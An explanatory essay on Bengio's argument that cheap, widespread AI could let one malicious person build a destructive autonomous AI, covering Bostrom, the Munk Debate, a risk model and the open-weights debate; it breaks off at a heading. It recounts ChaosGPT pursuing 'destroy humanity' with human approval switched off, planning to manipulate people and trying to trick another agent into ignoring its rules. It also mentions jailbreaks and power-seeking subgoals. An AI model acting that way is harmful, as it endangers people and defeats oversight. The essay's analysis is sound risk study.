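# Will cheap, widespread powerful AI inevitably let someone build a destructive autonomous AI?

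## Bengio's argument of May 2023 and who might act on it

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In 2023 he defined a rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could cause catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity, whether or not any human intended it. He argued that May that once the instructions for building such a system are widely available, one malicious person is enough to turn it against everyone else, even if other people know how to build safe AI. Other researchers disputed this within weeks.

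Calling the outcome inevitable combines three claims: that someone will try to build a destructive AI, that someone will succeed, and that nobody can prevent it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that is given a goal and then plans and acts without a human approving each step. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend and what is good for people. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add, meant to stop a model from helping with harm or causing it. How long these last depends on who runs the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer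 cannot recall it. Proliferation is the spread of powerful AI to many people through such downloads, published methods and falling costs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that these categories overlap. Deliberately building a rogue AI falls into more than one of them, because the builder misuses the technology and may create a system that nobody, including the builder, controls.

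### From two hypotheses to "genocidal humans"

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) is laid out like a proof, with definitions and hypotheses before claims. Hypothesis 1 is that machines could have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Bengio writes that anyone rejecting it would have to believe that human thought has a supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware.

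Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans. It could copy itself onto many computers and pool what the copies learn, and it could read the whole internet, which no human can do through eyes and ears. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains some tricks for learning that AI still lacked. But brains evolved to run on only about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses roughly a million.

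Three claims follow. Claim 1 is that people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans in all areas) that pursues goals autonomously, since researchers already know how to train less capable goal-directed systems. Users would probably state the goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a malicious one. Claim 2 is that such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio's example is an AI that, when asked to fix climate change, designs a virus to decimate the human population because the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. Claim 3 is that someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known. Two decades of safety research suggest that alignment is hard to achieve, so failure is clearly possible.

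In Claim 3, Bengio states that a rogue AI *could* come about, and he grants the objector that "could" does not mean "will". He tries to get from one to the other in a passage headed "Genocidal Humans", where he describes discovery of the recipe as "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 does not support this, because it assumes that somebody has already found the principles.

Bengio argues that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. Anger at injustice, hatred that grows out of racism, conspiracy theories or cults, sociopathy and psychotic episodes already lead people to violence. The damage has been limited so far because such people are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to do catastrophic harm. A public recipe gives individuals those means, especially once many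 people can get the code and hardware. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise, and its direct effects are local.

Bengio did not expect safeguards to be enough. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to "jailbreak" it, or write prompts that got around its restrictions. If hardware kept getting cheaper, any hacker could add their own instructions to a freely available model. He added that no model in 2023 was powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions.

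He sounded surer a month later. In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023), recorded before a public debate in Toronto, he said that once AIs smarter than people are easily accessible, it is "almost certain" that some people, out of malice or a misguided understanding of AI, will instruct them in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. He called such instructions almost certain but the catastrophes only possible, so even this stronger statement supports just the first of the three claims, that someone will try. The "Genocidal Humans" passage gives no estimate of how often an attempt would fail.

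The post also describes ways a destructive AI could arise without anyone intending harm. An agent with a harmless goal may adopt a harmful subgoal (an "instrumental goal"), such as seizing computing power or removing people in its way. Competing armies and companies may give their systems more autonomy than is safe, and the most capable and autonomous designs then spread. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, summarising the post, adds another way, in which developers specify a goal badly because what they care about is hard to measure.

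Solving alignment would make these accidents less likely, but someone could still build a destructive AI deliberately. The definition of alignment combines what the makers intend with what is good for people, and a malicious maker's intentions conflict with what is good for people. An AI that reliably does what such an owner wants is a better weapon. Max Tegmark, a physicist who argued on Bengio's side in Toronto, told The Hub that if a mass shooter had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, "it's the human being unaligned". Malicious makers could also choose not to use a published safety method.

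### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The worry that one technology could put everybody at the mercy of a few is older than Bengio's post, which cites its best-known statement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than care, since people cannot un-invent a technology.

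His main illustration is "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not have kept this secret, because others would have had the same idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have led every excluded student to guess at the reason, and it would not have stopped scientists abroad. Getting rid of all metal would have been impossible. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

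The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global authority can solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of global output that lasts more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

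In this scheme, the easier a weapon is to make, the less damage each use has to do to threaten civilisation. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If that team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Bengio's rogue AI is like the pathogen because one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

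Bostrom doubts that deterrence or censorship would protect such a world, and considers "extremely effective preventive policing". In a vignette he calls the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views, and a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He declines to say whether the protection outweighs these dangers.

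Citing Bostrom's paper in a footnote, Bengio writes that the risk has led some to consider a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen. He rejects this idea and does not think it would even work, because a government in control of a centralised AI would devote itself to staying in power, as authoritarian governments have done before, at the expense of human rights and of preventing AI catastrophes. He proposed regulation and treaties against powerful AI with autonomy, and AI designs without agency. He also proposed many social reforms, including less inequality, better schooling and mental health care for everyone, to reduce the number of people who would want to build a destructive AI.

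### Who would want to

Whether such people exist is a factual question, but researchers were slow to study it. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) found surprisingly little discussion of it, even among scholars of human extinction.

The standard case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the group had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts how Aum failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, turned to violence, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine for making earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Aum is good evidence that some people will try to cause mass destruction, but it is also evidence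 that success is difficult, since a committed organisation with several weapons programmes fell short of its aim by many orders of magnitude.

Kallenborn and Ackerman reason about individuals as Bostrom and Bengio do. Among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide, through despair, delusion or a private system of belief, that exterminating humanity would solve their problems. Members of a group, however, must share that motive, and few ideologies supply it. The paper identifies three that might. Some believers hold that they must destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can follow. Some extreme environmentalists want humanity gone for the sake of the biosphere; in 1989 a contributor to *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that puts reducing suffering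 first. It could make ending all human life seem kind, though no violent group has explicitly adopted it.

Even some of these groups would not want to kill everyone. RISE, a radical environmentalist group, wanted to repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened. It needed the planet to stay habitable, so an AI beyond anyone's control would be a poor tool for that plan.

The scarcity of such groups matters because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman observe, causing harm on this scale is currently much harder for one person than for several working together. A lone misanthrope needs accomplices and can seldom find them. An autonomous agent that could do their work would remove that obstacle. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider artificial superintelligence and note that a terrorist could ignore the guidance on aligning it. Overall, they judged terrorists extremely unlikely to destroy humanity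 in the near to medium term because of the expertise and money an attack would take, but they name AI among the advances that may lower this barrier considerably.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, is less reassuring. Under "malicious use", it has a section on the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents, which cites ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had recently told to destroy humanity. They argue that when many people have a dangerous technology, one person is enough to cause devastation, and that person may be reckless rather than malicious. If a single research team thinks the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the risks, it can release the model no matter how many other teams disagree, and everyone is then exposed to the risks.

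Hendrycks and colleagues' list of people who might unleash an AI includes sociopaths and psychopaths (around 3 per cent of the population, by their estimate), workers who have lost their livelihoods to automation, and users so attached to a chatbot that they demand its freedom. The list shows how varied these people could be, but not how many would act. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, and almost none of them ever attempt mass murder, let alone human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against overreacting, because keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few could entrench a totalitarian regime.

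Another group is the successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. They are neither violent nor obscure. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as saying that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". They also quote the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that humans "will not remain the crown of creation", which he finds acceptable, and report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called it "speciesist" to insist on human control. Sutton still held this view in 2026, when his lecture *The future of AI* at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. His abstract recommends embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), the computer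 scientist Stuart Russell told an audience of safety researchers that some people argue for getting rid of human beings altogether, and that he disagrees.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. He does not call for violence there, so he does not belong in the apocalyptic residual. But successionists, who see no wrong in AI displacing humanity, have less reason to keep an agent under control, and some of them have the skills and money that Aum lacked. They make the release of an unsafe system more likely, even if nobody gives it the goal of killing people.

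### Attempts, successes and time

The step from "some people would" to "it will happen" is partly arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of people able to act, *p* the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each person then causes a catastrophe that year with probability *pq*. The probability that none of the *n* people does so is (1 − *pq*)^*n*, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

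If a million people are able to act and each has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of trying in a given year, there will be one attempt a year on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent over ten years. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The table keeps *p* at one in a million and varies the number of people and the success rate.

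| People able to act | Chance that an attempt succeeds | At least one attempt in a year | Catastrophe in a year | Catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 63% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 63% |

Proliferation raises *n*. The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders at equal cost, affects *q*. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Here, that is the yearly risk with the release minus the yearly risk without it.

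Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, published a model of this kind. If *E* people or groups hold a means of ending civilisation and each uses it with probability *P* per year, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. With a million holders and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance for each, the median is roughly 700 years, the same as in the first row of the table. Sotos has no separate *q* because the weapon in his model never fails. He counts in *E* only those who can both make and deliver it, so defences work by reducing *E*. Applying this to AI would assume that everyone with access to a powerful model already has a working means of ending civilisation, which is the point in dispute.

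Using an average for *p* can also give the wrong probability of an attempt. If one person in a million is certain to try and the rest never would, the average is still one in a million, but an attempt is certain. It would be 63 per cent likely if each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of trying.

Bengio's social reforms aim to reduce the risk by changing people. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes deradicalisation to shrink the apocalyptic residual, together with a map of where the dangerous technologies lie. In the first row of the table, halving *p* would halve the risk. Bostrom expects a much smaller reduction, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because he is unsure by several orders of magnitude how many destroyers a given technology would require, and a halving is a small step on that scale. Halving the number of would-be attackers also makes little difference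 where the danger is already overwhelming. With ten expected successes a year, it would still leave the yearly risk above 99 per cent.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one person's attempt makes nobody else more or less likely to try, and one failure is no evidence about the next attempt. The first assumption is doubtful because attacks inspire imitators. The second matters more for inevitability. If it holds, the risk climbs to 1 per cent in ten years and 63 per cent in a thousand. But the one-in-a-thousand figure could instead be the chance that the available AI can do the job at all, with anyone who tries succeeding if it can. Failures would then be evidence that it can't, further attempts with the same AI would add almost no risk, and the total would stay near 0.1 per cent over ten years or a thousand. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, and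 whether the AI can do the job has to be asked again for each more capable model.

Any argument for inevitability also relies on risk accumulating over time. If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero for every *r* above zero. This is true even of a yearly risk of one in a billion, so showing that disaster is certain "in the long run" establishes very little by itself.

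Disaster is not certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. For example, a risk that starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every decade gives a total risk of only about 1.5 per cent over all future time. If the risk falls more slowly, say as 0.1 per cent divided by the number of years elapsed, the sum is infinite and disaster is certain in the limit, but the probability would take about 10^300 years to reach 50 per cent.

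Defences determine whether the real risk would fall, and Sotos is pessimistic about them, at least in biology. A defence has to be in place everywhere, and someone has to activate it in time. Each new kind of attack may also need its own defence. He calculates that if living things are vulnerable to a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the exposure lasts a million years.

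## ChaosGPT and the Munk Debate of June 2023

In April 2023, a month before Bengio's post, an anonymous YouTuber told an AI program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and filmed what it did. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a new and freely available tool. Auto-GPT writes its own prompts after the first, whereas a chatbot waits for the user to write each one. The user gives Auto-GPT a name, a character and some goals, and a language model breaks the goals into smaller steps. In each round the model writes its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then the program acts. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other GPT agents. The files served as its memory.

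Auto-GPT normally asks its user to approve each action. The YouTuber switched on "continuous mode", which removes that check, despite a warning that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The Quint lists five goals for the program: destroy humanity, dominate the world, cause chaos and destruction, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal.

ChaosGPT began by googling the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it then concluded that it needed more power to get such a weapon and could gain that power by legally manipulating people on Twitter. It also enlisted a second agent, running on OpenAI's model GPT-3.5, to research weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy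 Humanity’* (2023) reports that the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributes ChaosGPT's failure to a lack of intelligence and means. Agents of that generation planned badly over long stretches and repeated their mistakes, and this one had no access to anything more dangerous than a Twitter account. Safeguards played a small and inconsistent part. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT itself ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model refused to research weapons for another agent but complied with the plan when its user had cast it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". ChaosGPT also ran through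 OpenAI's service, so the company could have ended the experiment by closing an account, which would not have been possible if the model had run on the YouTuber's own computer.

The episode shows only that if a tool accepts any goal, someone will type in the worst one. This was among the first things anybody did with Auto-GPT. It is poor evidence of intent to kill, since giving an order that cannot succeed has no consequences, and many people who would do it for a video would stop if they thought it might work. But a capable agent would pursue the goal even if the person who typed it was joking.

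In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio mentions ChaosGPT as an illustration, "as a joke for now", and asks what such an instruction might do five or ten years later. One of his remedies was AI without agency, an "oracle" that answers questions and has no goals of its own. Auto-GPT worried him because it had turned ChatGPT, which only answers prompts, into an agent by putting a simple program around it. Bengio concedes that anyone could do the same to a safe oracle, so a recipe for safe AI is not enough unless people also follow it.

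### The motion and the vote

On 22 June 2023 four researchers debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and also a Turing Award winner, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub. He took "existential" to mean the end of civilisation or a setback it could never recover from.

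Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed in the hall, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket holders. Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), reported an initial result of 61 per cent in favour. The official tally was 64 per cent, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, points out that nobody outside Munk Debates knew how many people returned ballots, so the shift could be noise. Most voters still agreed with the motion, though an audience vote is not evidence about AI.

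The speakers were much further apart than the vote suggests. In von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent, LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell considered it negligible. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's figure as 10 to 50 per cent. A commenter, apparently Bengio, corrected him, explaining that this was the probability of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

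Tegmark told The Hub that AI could wipe people out in three ways. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, a malicious owner might order an obedient AI to kill people, or competition might push companies, armies and governments to hand decisions to AI until humans had lost control. He used "rogue AI" only for the first case, whereas Bengio's definition also covers an AI that somebody made destructive on purpose. Tegmark's example of malicious users was American mass shooters, who really do want to kill people, while ChaosGPT's maker may not have been serious. He added that AI would become the fastest way to discover any other technology, including a bioweapon, so people who cannot control AI cannot control anything else either.

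His remedy in 2023 was to pause development, and he had helped lead a public call for a pause that spring. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Such a ban would keep the recipe from everyone, including malicious people, but it would help much less once the recipe was public.

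### Whether anyone would build an unsafe AI

LeCun saw AI safety as "just another engineering problem". Nobody had yet invented a design for human-level AI, he argued, so asking how to make it safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He told The Hub that such an AI would not emerge by surprise. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. In his view, the machines would not want to dominate, because that drive comes from human evolution in hierarchical groups and not from intelligence. If engineers found they could not make the technology safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

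His precedent was nuclear power. In the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and the US government paid for a large rocket project, Orion. All of it stopped because of radiation and the danger of spreading nuclear material.

The weakness is in the word "we", because safeguards that one builder chooses do not bind another. LeCun himself said that there is no incentive to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions", and Bengio's argument is about people who have them. The nuclear precedent has the same weakness, since governments gave up nuclear cars but kept building nuclear bombs, which were meant to be dangerous. Nuclear material is also so hard to get that a private enthusiast could not have continued Orion alone, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model faces no such obstacle.

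Bengio answers the same objection in his FAQ, where it is worded almost identically ("you just don't build it"). He replies that people can be greedy, malicious or wrong, and that even careful people take extreme risks. In 1945 American scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite uncertainty about whether it could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. He also doubts that people could rely on an off switch, because software is easy to copy, an AI might spread before anybody noticed how capable it had become, and people who depended on its services might resist turning it off.

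LeCun also called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe". These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. He doubted that making them larger would lead to human-level AI, and bet that within five years they would disappear, replaced by systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan. He had such a system in mind but had not built it, and admitted that he did not know whether it would work.

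The bet runs until June 2028, but by December 2026 he looked likely to lose it. Instead of replacing large language models, developers had trained them to reason and to act as agents, and they still powered the leading AI systems. This is a problem for his wider case. He said engineers would not scale up an unsafe design, but if he was right that this design is intrinsically unsafe, the industry spent those years doing so. If he was wrong, his judgement of which designs are safe deserves less trust. Even if companies do switch to something better, the language models people have already downloaded will still exist.

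### Whether AI gives a bad actor anything new

Mitchell was more sceptical than LeCun about how capable AI would become. She told The Hub that the malicious user was "the only plausible one" of the scenarios, but she did not believe that AI offers some new and extraordinarily powerful way to destroy humanity that existing technology does not.

One of her reasons was that AI systems had no desires or agency and were tools that people used. She thought news reports obscured how much of the work humans did. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. Mitchell found that a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested the hiring service and typed everything in, and that the model could not reach the web. ChaosGPT fits her description less well, because it lacked competence more than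 autonomy. A human chose its character, its goals and the continuous mode, but the program then picked its own searches and wrote its own tweets.

Her other reason was that societies are resilient. Complex societies can be fragile, she said, but their institutions and technologies also form layers of protection against sudden shocks, and an attack would have to get through all of them. The record of terrorism, including Aum Shinrikyo's failure, supports her, but the attackers in that record were all human. Bengio replies in the FAQ that societies developed their protections against people, and that it is unclear how well these would hold against a stronger intelligence. Cyber defences, for example, deal with one piece of malicious code that a human has carefully written, not with many different attacks that an AI launches at once.

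Resilience also depends on the harm. A society can recover from a power cut or a wave of fraud because enough of it still works to repair the damage, but an engineered pandemic could disable the hospitals and supply chains needed for the response. Mitchell's argument is good evidence that most attacks with AI would fall short of extinction, but weaker evidence about the rare attack designed to defeat several layers of defense at once.

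Asked about existential risk, Mitchell said she could not possibly answer what AI would be like in 500 years, and she kept to current systems and the near future. Bengio's claim, however, is about what would happen if a recipe for superintelligence became widely available. Someone who thinks no such recipe is coming soon can agree with Mitchell about the next few years and still not know what would happen if one came.

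### Defenders with AI of their own

LeCun told The Hub that bad actors have been a concern since the first tools, and that people have always found countermeasures. Even if malicious people got hold of a strong system, he expected their opponents to have a stronger one because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". He gave the example of social networks, which rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

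Content moderation is an easy case for the defence. The company owns the platform where the attack takes place, can delete a post after people have seen it, and survives its mistakes. A filter that catches 999 of every 1,000 bad posts is excellent, but with the same success rate against 1,000 attempts a year to cause irreversible harm, it would let through one a year on average. Superior numbers and money help defenders only if they can detect an attack and act on it before the harm is done, wherever it might happen.

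Still, LeCun had found a gap in Bengio's argument. In his May post, Bengio argues that someone could build a superhuman rogue AI and that this would endanger humanity, but he does not show that the AI would defeat people who have advanced AI themselves. An AI able to overwhelm the world of 2023 might fail if governments and companies had already spent two years using equally capable systems to repair software, spot new pathogens and design treatments. Such a head start is normal when technology spreads, because the richest laboratories get a capability first and a lone attacker gets it once it is cheap. Bengio himself relies on this imbalance in the FAQ, where he argues that organisations developing dangerous AI in secret would probably have less money and fewer top scientists.

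Bengio gave two replies in the FAQ. He agreed that AI could help defend against rogue AI, but said that defenders would first need an AI they could trust, and nobody knew how to make a superhuman one safe. He wanted far more research on this and would not rely on it alone. His second reply was about speed. He worried most that somebody would find a better algorithm and, with the data and computing power already in use, produce an AI much more intelligent than any other. Its owners would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and no defender would have anything comparable. He accepted that society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough.

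A sudden leap in AI capability is a serious possibility, but it fits badly with the fear of cheap, widespread AI. Large companies and states carry out training runs on the scale Bengio describes, so the first to hold such a system would probably be a well-funded laboratory, not a lone misanthrope. That is a reason to worry about accidents and recklessness at such laboratories. Where powerful AI is cheap and widespread, defenders have it too. A lone attacker then wins only if attacking is easier than defending with similar AI, or if defenders cannot trust their own systems. Attacking may be easier in biology, because one person can release a pathogen, while protecting a population takes millions of doses. In 2023 neither side showed whether attack or defense would be easier in general.

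### Four probabilities

Bengio's FAQ opens with a poll that makes this missing step explicit. It asks experts to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming that no relevant regulation arrives:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will intentionally give it a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
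- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then *P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B))(1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent.

Suppose that A has a probability of 50 per cent, B 90 per cent, C 50 per cent and D 90 per cent. The risk is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 4.8 per cent. Making B certain raises it only to 5 per cent, while lowering D from 90 to 50 per cent raises it to about 24 per cent. Taking ChaosGPT as proof that B will happen therefore barely changes the total. Mitchell disagrees with Bengio largely about A, at least for the near future. LeCun expected human-level AI eventually, but disagreed about C because he trusted engineers, and about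 D because he trusted the defenders' resources.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This holds only if people who would give a catastrophic instruction are rare. If one person with access would do so, the restriction will very probably exclude that person. If 10,000 would, about ten will keep access, and B is still practically certain. In that case, access rules would have to select people as well as reduce their number. For a system far ahead of all others, Bengio wanted handlers with high ethical standards and rigorous training, and a committee rather than one person to decide what anyone may ask of it in the first tests.

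## The dispute over open models and Bengio's search for a remedy

After the Munk Debate, the dispute turned to the practical question of whether developers should publish the weights (the trained parameters) of powerful models. People who download weights get more than the public recipe Bengio had worried about, because they get a trained model without paying for the training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, calculate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, worth about $6 million.

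### Hinton's call for a ban

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, wants a ban on open release. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre quote him comparing open release to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American electronics chain. He also said that slowing the global spread of AI is no longer feasible because the economic incentive to speed up is too great. R&D World reports that cybersecurity is one of his reasons for opposing the release of weights.

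Someone who thinks the spread of AI is unstoppable may still have reason to ask for a ban on releasing model weights. A company would lose much less from that ban than from a ban on development, because it could still sell access to its models. But the ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer, since anyone can copy the weights once they are released anywhere.

The nuclear comparison fits the economics of AI quite well. Making the fissile material is the hard part of building a bomb, and training is the expensive part of building a model, so publishing weights is more like handing out enriched uranium than publishing a physics textbook. But the comparison fits poorly with how people use models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. Hinton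 was talking about big models, and a ban on those could exempt the farmers' model, but big models have harmless uses too.

### The case for release

In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen used the nuclear comparison to argue the opposite. According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he grants that misuse is a real risk but argues that AI is mathematics and code, which nobody can contain like plutonium. In his view, stopping it would take totalitarian oppression, which would destroy the society it was supposed to protect. He would prosecute AI-assisted crimes under existing law and use AI for cybersecurity, biological defence and public safety. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he also worries big companies will use false claims about risk to win government protection from competitors.

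If nobody can contain AI, as Andreessen claims, then malicious people will get it, as Bengio says. Criminal law deters people who fear prison, but not those Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Protection against them would depend almost entirely on defensive AI, which LeCun relied on in his argument at the debate.

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches AI, was more concerned with who would hold power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and could undo some of the Enlightenment's social gains by concentrating power. Shortly before, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology come from the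 people in control. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* extends the same worry to individuals, suggesting that if AI becomes central to life, owning a model could be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

Bengio also fears concentrated power, so the disagreement is about which danger is greater. Publishing a model weakens a monopoly by giving more people the model, so more people can misuse it. Spreading copies is safer than trusting a few companies if the police and other people's AI can contain what one owner does with a copy, but not if one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe.

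Howard also hopes that with open models, society can work together to understand and counter the harms. Open-source software benefits from having many people look for flaws. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig rejects the analogy between such software and open models, arguing that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. The maintainers of a program can also send a fix to its users, but nobody can repair the copy of a model that an attacker keeps, so what outsiders learn from an open model mostly helps protect people from later models.

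Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want faster technological progress because its benefits are so large. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses them sympathetically in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He also describes "polytheistic AI", an idea popular among opponents of a single global AI project. The idea is that if many companies and people develop many AIs, none will grow far more powerful than the others. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last. It took deliberate effort by Ethereum's community to cut the share of its dominant software from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster. A balance of power also doesn't restrain someone who doesn't mind being destroyed in return.

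In the United States, supporters of open release have been winning. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Measuring what a release adds

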